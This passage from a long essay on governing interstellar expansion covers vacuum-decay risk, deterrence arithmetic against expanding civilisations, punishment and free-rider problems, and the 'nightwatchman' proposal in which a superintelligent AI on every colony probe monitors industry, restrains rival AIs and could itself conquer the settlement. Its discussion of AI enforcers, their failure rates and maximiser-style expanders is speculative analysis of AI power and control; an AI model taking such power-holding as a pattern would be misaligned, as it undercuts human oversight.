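Stone and colleagues report an average of 19%, which seems inconsistent with the individual answers, since five replies of at least 90% would alone bring the average of the 20 replies to at least 22.5%. *Vacuum Decay*, the team's online summary, gives 36% for the respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own judgement highly. With so few replies, none of these averages means much. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared the press would present the results as a warning about particle accelerators.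 Stone and colleagues say the survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned experiments.

In *Destroying the universe* (2026), Damon Binder puts the chance that the vacuum is metastable at about 90%, higher than the survey's average. He thinks that deliberately triggering its decay is probably impossible even for a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy, and gives about a 25% chance that it could ever be done. Multiplying the survey's two averages gives about 9% for the same question. Binder treats the possibility as a danger to guard against and a reason not to let everyone settle space without rules.

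Even vacuum decay would not make extinction universal. A collapse that began here could not travel faster than light, so cosmic expansion would keep it from ever reaching the galaxies outside the reachable universe, which are over 95% of those in the observable universe. Some nearer galaxies might escape too. In Binder's model, if settlers travel at the speed of light, a collapse that starts behind them never catches up with the frontier, so the survivors would include the fastest expanders.

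### Moral objections, and why pessimists might cooperate

Smart makes the most direct moral objection, that killing people who want to live is wicked even if it is painless. The 990 contented civilisations have harmed nobody and would lose everything they have. Traditional utilitarians would also object to the loss of all the good lives that might have followed.

The ethical case for extinction could also be wrong. It relies on a contested view of how suffering compares with happiness, and nobody could reverse the decision. Tomasik himself came to believe in 2013 that happiness has no value in itself, and by 2022 he again thought that it has a little, though never enough to outweigh extreme suffering.

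In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik presents the pessimistic view using Ursula K. Le Guin's story of a joyful city that depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. He argues that anyone who thinks the city should not exist should have doubts about settling space, where he expects much more suffering for each happy life. Yet he sees no acceptable way to prevent space settlement. Most people would regard the collapse of civilisation as a catastrophe and a world government that banned the technology for settling space as a dystopia. Even a benign government that imposed such a ban would probably fall eventually.

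He therefore wants people who fear space settlement to bargain for a more humane version of it. By cooperating, they have a better chance of preventing a good part of the suffering than the tiny chance they have of getting everything they want through obstruction. They may also be mistaken about settlement. Tomasik estimates a 30% chance that it would reduce suffering overall, in which case obstructing it would do harm even by their own standard.

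Groups with different values also deal with one another repeatedly. Tomasik compares this to Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. The most successful programs retaliated but never cheated first. Knutsson mentions a further reason, based on the idea that a choice is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. People who decide to destroy everyone whose future they disapprove of should expect others like them, with different values, to reach the same decision.

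Tomasik's last reason is that a hostile campaign could damage the reputation of people who want to reduce suffering. Nearly everyone already cares about preventing suffering, and he fears that such a campaign would make "suffering reducers" a term of abuse. Opponents would then be less willing to listen to suffering reducers about how to treat animals and digital minds in the settlements that get built anyway.

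## Harsh punishment of those who expand

Deterrence means preventing an act by credibly threatening to harm whoever commits it. It might stop the ten without killing anyone, whereas extinction would kill the 990 contented civilisations to stop them. If the ten knew that the others would destroy any civilisation that tried to settle the empty galaxies, they might decide to stay at home.

In the version discussed here, many independent powers threaten to punish expansion, and none can give the others orders. Each decides for itself whether an expedition deserves punishment and whether to help punish it. A singleton can punish too, but it also makes the rules alone, allocates territory and can control the launchers. A threat works only if the would-be expander considers it and decides not to go, while physical prevention, such as disabling a launcher, works regardless.

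### How likely capture would have to be

Suppose an agent keeps something worth *h* to it by staying at home. If it launches and escapes, it gains *V* instead. If the other powers catch it, which happens with probability *q*, they destroy it and it gets nothing. Launching is then worth (1 − *q*)*V* on average, so the threat deters the agent only if

*h* > (1 − *q*)*V*

If, for example, escape (*V*) is worth 1,000 times as much to an agent as staying home (*h*), the chance of capture must exceed 99.9% to deter it. The required chance rises with how much the agent values more territory, so threats work best on the agents least inclined to expand. Someone who wants a comfortable life has little use for a second galaxy, and if escape is worth only twice as much as staying, a 50% chance of capture is about enough. A paperclip maximiser, or a utilitarian who counts every happy life equally, may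 value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one. To deter such an agent from leaving one galaxy for a billion, the chance of escape would have to be below one in a billion.

If the powers cannot catch nearly everyone, they could try a penalty worse than destruction. Let *P* be what the penalty is worth to the agent, with destruction counted as zero. The condition becomes

*h* > (1 − *q*)*V* + *qP*

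The table keeps *V* at 1,000 times *h*.

| Chance of capture | What the penalty must be worse than |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0 (destruction) |
| 99% | −9*h* |
| 90% | −110*h* |
| 50% | −998*h* |
| 10% | −8,990*h* |

If the chance of capture is 50%, the agent will be deterred only if it fears the penalty almost a thousand times as much as it values everything it has at home.

The economist Gary Becker analysed the same trade-off for ordinary crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model, an offender who is neutral about risk is deterred equally by a 1% increase in the chance of punishment and a 1% increase in its severity. Catching offenders takes police and courts, but raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a state can save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily.

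For expanders, this reasoning points towards the lower rows of the table. But the certainty of capture matters more here than in Becker's model, because an expander that the powers catch also loses the galaxies it hoped to gain. At a 50% chance of capture and a penalty of −998*h*, increasing the chance by 1% (to 50.5%) lowers the expected value of launching by about 10*h*, while making the penalty 1% harsher lowers it by only about 5*h*.

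### Locusts, cruelty and extortion

A locust values nothing at home, so its *h* is zero. If destruction is the worst that can happen to it, any chance of escape makes launching worthwhile. The threat of torture would not deter it either, because it cares only about its own spread and not about pain.

A threat that deters only some expanders could also make those who still expand worse on average. Settlers who wanted to fill a few galaxies with good lives might stay home because they had something to lose, while those who cared only about spreading would leave anyway.

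For agents that can suffer, a penalty worse than destruction would probably mean prolonged torture, or harm to those they love. The powers would have to keep the means and the will to inflict it for billions of years, and sometimes carry it out. The earlier example of a million settlements produced about 10,000 launches in a million years. If the threat prevented 99% of them, there would still be about 100. With a 50% chance of capture, the powers would inflict the penalty about 50 times, and about 50 expanders would escape.

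The same ability would be useful for extortion. A power that can impose a fate worth −998*h* could demand half of a peaceful neighbour's stars. Even if the neighbour thought the threat had only a 1% chance of being serious, its expected loss from refusing would be about ten times the value of everything it owned.

One defence against extortion is a firm policy of ignoring threats, since there is little point in threatening someone who never gives in. But an agent with this policy would also ignore threats of punishment for expanding. The powers would want their neighbours to yield to good threats and resist bad ones, and they might disagree about which threats were good.

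### Catching someone who is already leaving

Suppose an expander launches from a place *d* light years from the nearest power willing to chase it, and flies directly away at speed *v*, measured as a share of light speed. News of the launch takes *d* years to arrive, during which the expander travels another *vd* light years. A pursuer that leaves immediately at speed *u* therefore starts *d*(1 + *v*) light years behind and closes the gap at a rate of *u* − *v*. Adding the *d* years spent waiting for the news, the time from launch to capture is

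*d*(1 + *u*) / (*u* − *v*)

The table takes *d* as 100 light years and gives the pursuer 99% of light speed.

| Expander's speed (share of light speed) | Years from launch to capture | Light years the expander covers first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 406 | 203 |
| 80% | 1,050 | 840 |
| 90% | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| 98% | 19,900 | 19,500 |
| 99% | never | no limit |

The time a chase takes is proportional to the distance from which it starts. The 2,200-year chase would take less than five days if the punisher were only as far away as Pluto, and about 55 million years if the nearest power willing to punish were in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Threats are therefore most credible within a single solar system. One government could also keep order there, since, as Crawford points out, a message takes only about five hours to reach Pluto, less time than one took to cross the thirteen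 American colonies in 1787.

A pursuer that is no faster than the expander can still follow it to its destination. At 99% of light speed and a starting distance of 100 light years, the pursuer would arrive about 200 years after the expander. On Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year schedule for building a swarm of collectors, the expander could send out a new generation of probes long before then.

An expander has to stop to build copies, which lets a pursuer gain on it but also turns one target into many. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, makes a similar point about probes that mutate into predators and hunt the others. If the predators also have to stop to replicate, they gain nothing from their prey's stops. Predators that arise east of the home system cannot catch the probes spreading west before those probes reach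 the far edge of the galaxy.

Wiley allows that the predators could protect the region behind them, and that enough groups of predators, arising on every side, could enclose the expansion. This is the most favourable case for punishment by many powers. If the 990 live all around the ten, some of them will be ahead of any ship that leaves, but they would have little warning. A ship launched at 90% of light speed towards a power 100 light years away arrives about 11 years after the news of its launch, and at 99% it arrives about one year after.

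Punishers would also have to notice the launch. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, considers a primitive fusion-powered probe approaching Earth at 12% of light speed. He roughly estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect the probe's heat 12 to 24 hours before impact, when it is 10 to 20 times as far away as the Sun. Stealthy probes could be much harder to detect.

The powers could instead punish the home that the expander left behind, since it cannot escape. This might not bother a faction that had taken everything it cared about with it, but it would give the government at home a strong reason to prevent launches, which it could do with police and inspections that work far better at short range. But if the government failed, the powers would have to either kill billions of people for something a tiny faction had done or show that they had been bluffing, and neither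 would stop the ship.

### Suppressing self-replicating probes

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that civilisations might act against expansion without any central authority. They were replying to the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought that any advanced civilisation would send out self-replicating probes, and that the absence of probes here means nobody else exists. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), Sagan and Newman answered that the descendants of a single probe, multiplying exponentially, could convert the entire mass of the galaxy into copies within two million years, and that any species intelligent enough to build such a probe would recognise the danger. The *Self-replicating spacecraft* article on Kris Yotam's wiki adds that they expected civilisations to try to destroy any probes as soon as they detected them.

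Exponential growth makes early detection very important. A thirty-gram probe would need about 142 doublings to use up a galaxy with the mass of a hundred billion Suns, or one doubling every 14,000 years if the process took two million years. If the powers destroyed 99.9% of the probes, the survivors would make up the loss in ten doublings, or 140,000 years. The powers would have to find almost every probe or keep hunting forever.

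Tipler had already argued that engineers could design probes so that mutated copies would not work. Wiley supports him by comparing probe replication to cell division. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion acts of copying, roughly one per star. The cells of a human body divide about 100,000 times as often in a lifetime, yet many people never develop cancer. This makes accidental runaway replication seem less likely, but it gives little reason to worry less about locusts, because Wiley explicitly sets aside the deliberate release of destructive probes.

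A voluntary ban would have difficulty preventing deliberate launches. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, says that arguments for such a ban treat each civilisation as if it had a single will, which is plainly false of humanity. Once the technology is good enough, a very small group could build an illegal fleet. This matters so much in the debate about aliens because, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains, only one civilisation has to send probes for them to reach every star.

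The probes might also be hard to find. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* takes Sagan and Newman's warning seriously but notes that machines could spread without replicating uncontrollably. A runaway swarm that consumes planets is the easiest kind to suppress, because it is easy to see and no one wants it. A careful expander that takes one asteroid in each system might go unnoticed for a long time.

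Also in 1983, the physicist and novelist David Brin discussed a far harsher form of suppression in his essay *The Great Silence*, in which self-replicating "deadly probes" home in on the radio signals of young civilisations and destroy them. If anyone built such probes even once, every later civilisation in the galaxy would be at risk. Brin considered this as a possible explanation for why we have not detected other civilisations, and did not recommend it as a policy.

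Deadly probes would avoid some weaknesses of punishment, because they could already be in place near a new civilisation and would act automatically. But they would kill contented civilisations along with expanders, and they would not deter anyone who had never heard of them.

A population of hunting machines might not even eliminate its prey. Forgan tested Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand's idea that some probes mutate into predators and consume the others for parts. Forgan simulated both kinds of probe at a network of 500 stars in the Milky Way. At each star, prey multiplied until they ran short of resources or predators ate them. Predators multiplied when prey were plentiful and died off when they were scarce. Both kinds also travelled to neighbouring stars.

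In most runs, the predator and prey populations stabilized or kept oscillating, and prey survived across the galaxy, sometimes outnumbering the predators. With the values Forgan uses to test a single star, prey end up at about one twentieth of the number the star could support. Predators cannot wipe out the prey they depend on, because the predators starve as prey become scarce.

A police force with its own supply of energy and metal would not starve, so it might do better than Forgan's predators. But its targets might defend themselves. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) extends the equations so that the original probes can also prey on the predators.

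### Who would do the punishing

Punishment benefits everyone whom the expander would have displaced, but whoever chases the expander must supply all the resources. Suppose an expander would take territory worth 1 unit to each of 990 agents, and stopping it takes 10 units. Stopping it would save the group 990 units, but no single agent would use 10 units to save 1. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem. Unlike first-order free riders, who break the rule, second-order free riders obey it but leave others to enforce it.

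Even if each power would gain from acting alone, they might all wait. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Let one volunteer be enough, let the benefit to each of *N* powers be *b*, and let acting cost *c*, which is less than *b*. If they cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each acts with a probability that makes the others indifferent between acting and waiting. The chance that nobody acts is then

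(*c* / *b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

If the loss from acting is a tenth of the benefit, two powers will both fail to act 1% of the time. With 990 powers, the chance that none acts rises to about 10%. Even if every chase succeeded, the chance of capture would then be only 90%, far too low for the threat of destruction to deter an agent whose *V* is 1,000*h*.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined a possible solution in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their model, individuals interact repeatedly in groups and can follow a "moralistic" strategy of punishing people who fail to cooperate, people who fail to punish non-cooperators, and people who fail to punish those non-punishers. Once this strategy is common, everyone has a reason to cooperate and to help punish.

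This requires the members of a group to see what the others have done. If two powers live 100 light years from a launch, on opposite sides of it, neither can find out whether the other responded until 300 years after the launch. A power that had done nothing could also claim to be still preparing, and its neighbours might have to wait centuries to find out if that was true.

"Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups", by Boyd and Richerson, shows that moralistic punishment can stabilise any costly behaviour, whether or not the group benefits from it. The powers could therefore begin by punishing locusts and later punish anyone who left home for any reason, or who held the wrong religion. Once the custom was established, nobody could safely stop taking part.

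### Punishing the wrong party

Suppose one launch in a thousand is an attempt to expand, and the rest are scientific missions, traders or refugees. Suppose also that a monitoring system flags 99% of the expanders and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 launches, it would flag 99 expanders and 999 innocent parties, so about 91% of those flagged would be innocent. The powers could simplify the judgement by treating every interstellar launch as an offence, but they would then have to give up every other use of interstellar ships.

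Errors also weaken the threat, because staying at home is no longer safe. If the powers wrongly punish 10% of those who stay and catch 50% of those who leave, the penalty needed in the earlier example grows from −998*h* to about −1,250*h*, which does more harm to those wrongly punished.

A peaceful mission can easily look like an attack. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of the world's nuclear arsenal. A probe meant only to fly past might accidentally damage a hidden civilisation, which could then retaliate for fear of a second strike. A civilisation might also disguise its expedition as a rival's so that other powers would destroy the rival.

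### What nuclear deterrence can teach

Korhonen asks whether aliens would attack humanity simply because it might threaten them one day. In 1954, an American study group used similar reasoning when it proposed to President Eisenhower that the United States provoke a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious danger. Korhonen attributes the United States' decision not to do so partly to fear of retaliation, since even one bomber or missile that got through could destroy a city.

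An interstellar attacker would have similar worries. To escape punishment, it must identify all the important targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and face no third civilisation willing to intervene. If these conditions are independent and the attacker is 95% confident of each, the chance of punishment is 18.5%. At 90% confidence, it is 34%. Korhonen thinks odds like these would at least make attackers cautious. He roughly estimates that a threat to destroy 1–10% of everything a civilisation has is enough to deter it, based partly on a 2010 study that treated the ability to hit ten cities as a credible deterrent between the United States and Russia.

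These odds would deter few expanders. Under the first formula, an 18.5% chance of capture deters an agent only if escape is worth less than 1.23 times what it has at home. At 34%, the limit is about 1.5 times. A preventive attack does little more than remove a possible danger, whereas a successful expansion brings galaxies. Settling an empty galaxy also leaves no victim with a grudge. Korhonen believes that peaceful civilisations would have reason to unite against an aggressor, and cites simulations of international relations in which vigilant cooperators eventually do better than aggressive states. It is less clear that they would unite against an expander that had attacked nobody.

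His argument applies more directly to the punishing powers, because they would have to attack an armed stranger light years away. Their information would be badly out of date. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it.

Survivors could also retaliate. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen says little more than 700), which is a short time for powers that want to keep the peace for billions of years. Self-replicating machines could recover much faster. A distant civilisation that saw only the attack might also mistake the punisher for the aggressor.

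*Colder Wars*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, argues instead that mutual assured destruction will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. If so, an arrangement that relied on many powers threatening one another might collapse into war before it stopped anyone from expanding.

### One galactic club or many cliques

The powers would also have to agree on a rule. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), Forgan simulated whether civilisations in the Milky Way could come to share a rule. The question arose from the zoo hypothesis, which holds that aliens have agreed not to contact Earth. A single civilisation outside that agreement could break it by sending one message. A ban on expansion would have the same weakness, since one civilisation outside it could break it with a single launch.

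The simulation scattered civilisations across a ring-shaped region of the galaxy and gave each one a starting date and a lifetime. The first to appear became the leader of a group. A later civilisation joined if the leader's signals could reach it before it became advanced and the leader was still alive to communicate. Otherwise, it started its own group. Forgan ran the simulation 30 times for each combination of settings.

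In Forgan's simulations, the galaxy usually ended up with several "cliques" instead of one "club". When civilisations lived for about 100,000 years, even a thousand of them formed about three groups if they appeared at nearly the same time. If they appeared over roughly 100 million years, almost every civilisation was alone until there were more than 300 of them. With 500 civilisations, a single club required average lifetimes above 250,000 years. Forgan draws a stricter overall conclusion, that a single club would form only if all the civilisations lasted much longer than a million years and appeared quite close together in time.

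Having a very old civilisation at the beginning was not enough to unite everyone. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), an earlier paper by Forgan, explains that a shared culture would have to pass from one civilisation to the next without a break.

The simulation may be too pessimistic, because separate cliques could meet later and negotiate. It may also be too optimistic, because a civilisation that hears a rule while it is young can still reject it. Forgan expects cliques to bring very different views to any meeting, and thinks that if the whole galaxy followed one rule, some cliques would probably have imposed it on the others by political or military means. Those cliques would then have gone a long way towards creating a singleton. A threat also cannot deter newcomers who have not yet received it.

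### Torres's pessimism and Ćirković's reply

The philosopher Phil Torres, who now writes as Émile P. Torres, argues that neither a government nor a balance of threats could keep the peace among space colonies. Torres made the case in the journal *Futures* in 2018 and summarised it for Nautilus. The philosopher John Danaher sets it out formally in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018):

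1. Avoiding a catastrophic interstellar war requires a "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for a power strong enough to make everyone keep the peace.
2. Nobody could build an adequate one across interstellar space.
3. So if we colonise space, we cannot rule out such a war.

Torres expects settlers to change through natural selection and, more quickly, by redesigning their own bodies and minds. They would eventually become separate species with different languages, ideologies and emotions. Some might doubt that the others were conscious. Unable to trust their neighbours, they would arm themselves, and each side's defences would look to the other like preparation for an attack. Torres compares a cosmic government to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery, because it would respond too late to help.

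Torres thinks deterrence would fail because the victim of a first strike might have billions of species to suspect, and a threat to retaliate won't deter an attacker who can't be identified. Weapons have also often developed faster than defences against them. A species could then find it rational to strike first merely because it feared a future attack. Torres considers whether democracy or trade might keep the peace, but sees no guarantee that colonies would be democratic or trade with one another.

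Identifying the culprit is less of a problem with expansion than with a surprise attack, because an attacker can strike and disappear, while an expander has to occupy the territory it wants. Even if the powers never learned who sent it, they could see which galaxies it had taken, though perhaps only millions of years later.

Danaher thinks distance could make colonies more peaceful. They would not draw on the same resources, and he asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. That seems reasonable for people satisfied with their own stars, but it fails once two groups want the same unclaimed galaxies, even if neither has any interest in the other's home. Danaher also objects to basing policy on a chain of remote possibilities, since people who reason this way are the most likely to attack someone as a precaution.

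Torres concludes that humanity should delay colonisation for as long as possible. The year before, in *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (2017), Torres had argued that only a superintelligent singleton could prevent constant war on Earth as small groups gained access to terrible weapons. Together, these positions come close to Hanson's forecast of a world government that keeps everyone at home.

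The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He says Torres treats settlements of very different sizes as if they had the same problems. Delays within the solar system are trivial, and delays between nearby stars are similar to those ancient empires coped with. Only settlement across a galaxy or beyond involves delays of thousands or millions of years.

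Ćirković also finds some of the weapons absurd. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least as much energy as would be released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. The process would last tens of millions of years, giving the inhabitants plenty of time to prepare.

Ćirković argues that an invader would face defenders who knew the area far better and had shorter supply lines and more concentrated forces. They could also destroy whatever the invader had come to steal. Billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere, so plunder would make little sense. He adds that minds no longer shaped by biological evolution should lose much of the aggression that came with it, though he accepts that ideology could still cause conflict.

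Ćirković's strongest moral objection is to preventing diversity by force. Minds and cultures on Earth are likely to become much more varied even if nobody leaves. If variety leads to war, the same argument would justify suppressing it there too, which he considers repugnant. He also points out that by staying on Earth, as Torres advises, humanity would leave the galaxies to any aliens who did expand.

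Ćirković's argument is fairly persuasive as a reply about war, although his expectation that later minds will be peaceful is mostly a hope. But it also implies that expanders would be hard to punish. They are looking for the same undefended stars that make plunder pointless, and an expander that reaches an empty star system becomes its defender, with the advantages Ćirković describes. The punishers would then have to invade.

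Ćirković gives an example of selection for expansion when he argues against fearing paperclip maximisers. He supposes that a machine that maximises spaceships would easily beat one that maximises paperclips, and would then fill the universe with its own values.

### A police force that has already expanded

The powers could improve their odds by stationing pursuers closer to possible launches. By the pursuit formula, pursuers capable of 99% of light speed must start within 4.5 light years of a launch to catch an expander flying at 90% within a century. That is roughly the distance from the Sun to the nearest star, so the powers would need a base in or beside almost every settled system.

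They would also have to watch the unsettled systems, because a fugitive could stop in one and build a launcher. A force that did this across the reachable universe would occupy more territory than most of the expanders it was supposed to deter. It would have the fastest ships, weapons able to destroy a civilisation, and a way to replace its losses using local matter. It could decide to keep the galaxies for itself, and the 990 could not be sure of stopping it.

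Nobody outside the police force could deter it, because only its own ships would be fast enough to catch it. If each of the 990 ran its own part of the force, they could watch one another, but each would then have bases scattered among its neighbours' stars, and any that wanted to expand could always justify building more as police work.

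## Enforcers installed in every settlement in advance

A police force would be less likely to keep the galaxies for itself if its officers were machines with no aim except to enforce a short list of rules. Settlers could bring one to every new star. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, worked out such a scheme in August 2026. It calls the machines nightwatchmen, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Help from other stars would come too late, so the nightwatchmen would have to prevent violations themselves.

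### How the scheme would work

Under the scheme, no probe may leave the solar system without an artificial superintelligence on board, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. This nightwatchman enforces a universal code that prohibits seizing other people's property, destroying the universe, and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Its designers would finish the nightwatchman and the code before any probe left, even if that delayed the first departures. Preferably, they would wait until technology had almost stopped improving, so that they would know which dangers the nightwatchman has to recognise.

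The rule covers more probes than it needs to. Forethought grants that a very slow probe, or one that can't copy itself, is not a threat. But nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be to win a race for the galaxies, and a nightwatchman sent later might be unable to catch or overpower a colony that had already broken away.

Once the probe has founded a colony, the nightwatchman stays too strong for any combination of inhabitants to defeat. To stay that strong, it watches the growth of local industry and the creation of new superintelligences. Any new superintelligence must either share its aims or be too weak to interfere. The nightwatchman may have to monitor every large industrial facility and check what people do with their computers. The inhabitants otherwise govern themselves as they like.

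When the colonists want to send out ships, the nightwatchman lets a ship go only if it carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys any rules against wasteful racing. The copy applies the same test at the next star. In the selection argument, expanders win because their colonies inherit the urge to expand and nobody stops them. Here every colony also inherits an enforcer that can stop it, so no lineage can spread without one.

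Peaceful settlers might want a nightwatchman for their own reasons. Forethought imagines a bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will run hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and in return Andy will run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running hedonium looks much like one running copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for about two million years, and he will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. A nightwatchman at each end could check and enforce the agreement. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

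Legitimate authorities could change the code. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, each nightwatchman would update its code when the message arrived. Forethought leaves open who would vote and how.

### Where the idea came from

Forethought took up a passing suggestion in the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, and humanity delays building it until 2040. In the passage Forethought quotes, the supplement suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star system might have to carry "a nightwatchman ASI" to keep the colony from seizing resources that belong to others.

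Somebody must first decide what belongs to whom. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a forum post criticising the plan, says the supplement proposes claims on space resources that people can trade, possibly after a waiting period. The supplement also raises the possibility of releasing 10% of the resources now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium, and so on. It expresses concern that if people expect bargaining power to determine the shares, they will spend the years of fastest AI progress competing for larger shares instead of cooperating to reduce risks.

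If claims can be traded, a nightwatchman that protects property would stop an expander from taking galaxies but not from buying them. A commenter on *AI 2040* estimated that the plan gives each person about a ten-billionth of everything reachable, or two galaxies by Ord's count. Someone content with one galaxy might sell the other cheaply to a paperclip maximiser. The ten expanders could then end up owning most of what the other 990 started with, and the nightwatchmen would protect that ownership.

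The critic of the epilogue compares this with the privatisation of Russian state companies, in which ordinary people received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. The post's proposed remedy is to forbid all sales of space resources. The commenter doubts that many people would sell, since there may not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims.

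A year before Forethought's essay, Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposed a single night watchman for the Earth, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism, the construction of rival superintelligences and premature claims to space. Neyman imagines that in 1700 England had given the other major powers all its parts of Canada in exchange for the Milky Way outside the Earth. He argues that such a treaty should not bind anyone now, because its signatories could not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving up. For the same reason, if Singapore bought a large part of the light cone today and sent out probes to claim it, the night watchman should stop the probes.

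Neyman intends this as a transitional arrangement, which the major powers could amend or retire by consensus. A commenter argued that such a consensus would be difficult to negotiate, because any negotiation depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. On Earth, that fallback could be existing property rights without war, but nobody yet has property rights in empty galaxies. The powers might therefore have to agree on how to divide space before they would accept the watchman.

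The idea is older than any of these documents. After writing the post, Neyman learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about something very similar in 2022. Forethought also quotes a forum comment by Avi Parrack, who imagined a restrained system of provably safe intelligences, narrow automatic enforcement mechanisms, or a mixture of the two.

### Powerful, divergent and abundant

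Jordan Stone's *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (February 2026) gives a way to compare the nightwatchman with its alternatives. Stone argues that a disaster that spreads between stars becomes inevitable when there are many actors across space who are powerful enough to start one and who differ in their aims and decisions. If any of these conditions is missing, the danger shrinks. Stone wants a remedy that still lets people put the galaxies to good use, keeps lives worth living, and leaves people room to reflect and set their own goals.

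To remove any civilisation's power to start a disaster, Stone considers capping the resources each may own below the amount needed to start one. Only one strong enforcer would be allowed to exceed the cap, so it could easily defeat anyone who broke it. The enforcer would also have to stop civilisations from pooling their resources by overseeing their communications and drawing borders between them. Stone worries that such an enforcer is in deep tension with free will, and that it may drift, become corrupt or start a disaster itself.

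A limit like this could prevent experiments that need the energy of a whole star, but it would not stop anyone from launching probes. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fusion-powered probes with thirty-gram replicators, reaching one galaxy takes on average about as much energy as humanity now uses in 17 years. A limit low enough to prevent this would hold every civilisation close to humanity's present level of energy use. The limit would therefore have to apply to what expanders hold after they arrive, and somebody would have to go and take away the excess. An expander might also divide itself into many nominally separate civilisations, each just under the limit and all with the same aims.

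Stone's alternative is to rely on shared norms, with no special enforcer. If one civilisation exceeded the limit, several others would combine against it, partly to keep it from dominating them. But a few civilisations could agree that the limit was foolish and pool their resources. Stone thinks this would probably happen often with billions of civilisations.

If neither kind of enforcement worked, Stone would build oversight into the infrastructure of every civilisation. The idea comes from Jacob Watts, who imagines a distributed machine intelligence that checks for dangerous projects, instantly deletes everything irrelevant it observes, and can do little except alert others. This system is much less threatening than a nightwatchman because it couldn't conquer the colony it watches. It could give early warning of a forbidden launch, but if the nearest loyal force were at another star, the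 ship would probably be gone before help came.

Stone thinks divergence is the easiest condition to remove. Every star system could receive the same AI, so that all would use their stars in roughly the same way, and a central authority could send out updates. The systems would then succeed or fail together. Advanced civilisations might also converge without being forced to, if there are moral truths that they all discover. This would help only if every potential expander converged, and locusts don't care about moral truths.

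Stone's options for reducing abundance include staying at home, which Stone dismisses because it gives up nearly everything. The others resemble Ord's uninhabited energy farms and sealed virtual worlds, and both depend on whoever controls the machines. A fleet of obedient harvesters is the ideal tool for an expander, and the inhabitants of a virtual world could do nothing if its custodian began to expand.

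Forethought's nightwatchman proposal does not restrict abundance, but it prevents both the inhabitants and the enforcement machines from meeting the other two conditions together. The inhabitants may diverge as much as they like but cannot overpower the enforcers, which are powerful but all follow one code. Settlers keep more freedom than they would under identical systems or a ban on leaving home, but every settlement contains a machine that could conquer it.

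### How reliable each nightwatchman would have to be

Forethought calls for nightwatchmen reliable enough that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. If 10²² reachable stars each had a settlement with a nightwatchman that could fail independently, a 99% chance of no failure would require each nightwatchman to have about a one in a trillion trillion chance of failing over its lifetime.

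Redundancy makes this figure easier to approach than it looks. Four independent safeguards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, would all fail once in a trillion trillion cases. But making them independent is difficult. If a clever attack or an unforeseen physical process had a one-in-a-billion chance of disabling all four at once, there would be about ten trillion failures across 10²² settlements.

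Tests could not establish reliability of this kind. After *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate of one in a trillion trillion would therefore take about three trillion trillion trials, more than the number of stars available to host them. Forethought accepts that perfect reliability is out of reach today and hopes for backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification. Such a proof would apply to every copy of the software, but it would not reveal a mistake in the specification or in the engineers' assumptions about the hardware.

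Tests could still catch cruder mistakes. A reader of Forethought's essay suggested increasing each person's resources tenfold before anyone leaves the solar system, seeing what goes wrong, and then doing it again. About seven more tenfold increases would bring everyone up to their share of a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Failures during these tests would happen within a few light hours of everyone who could correct them.

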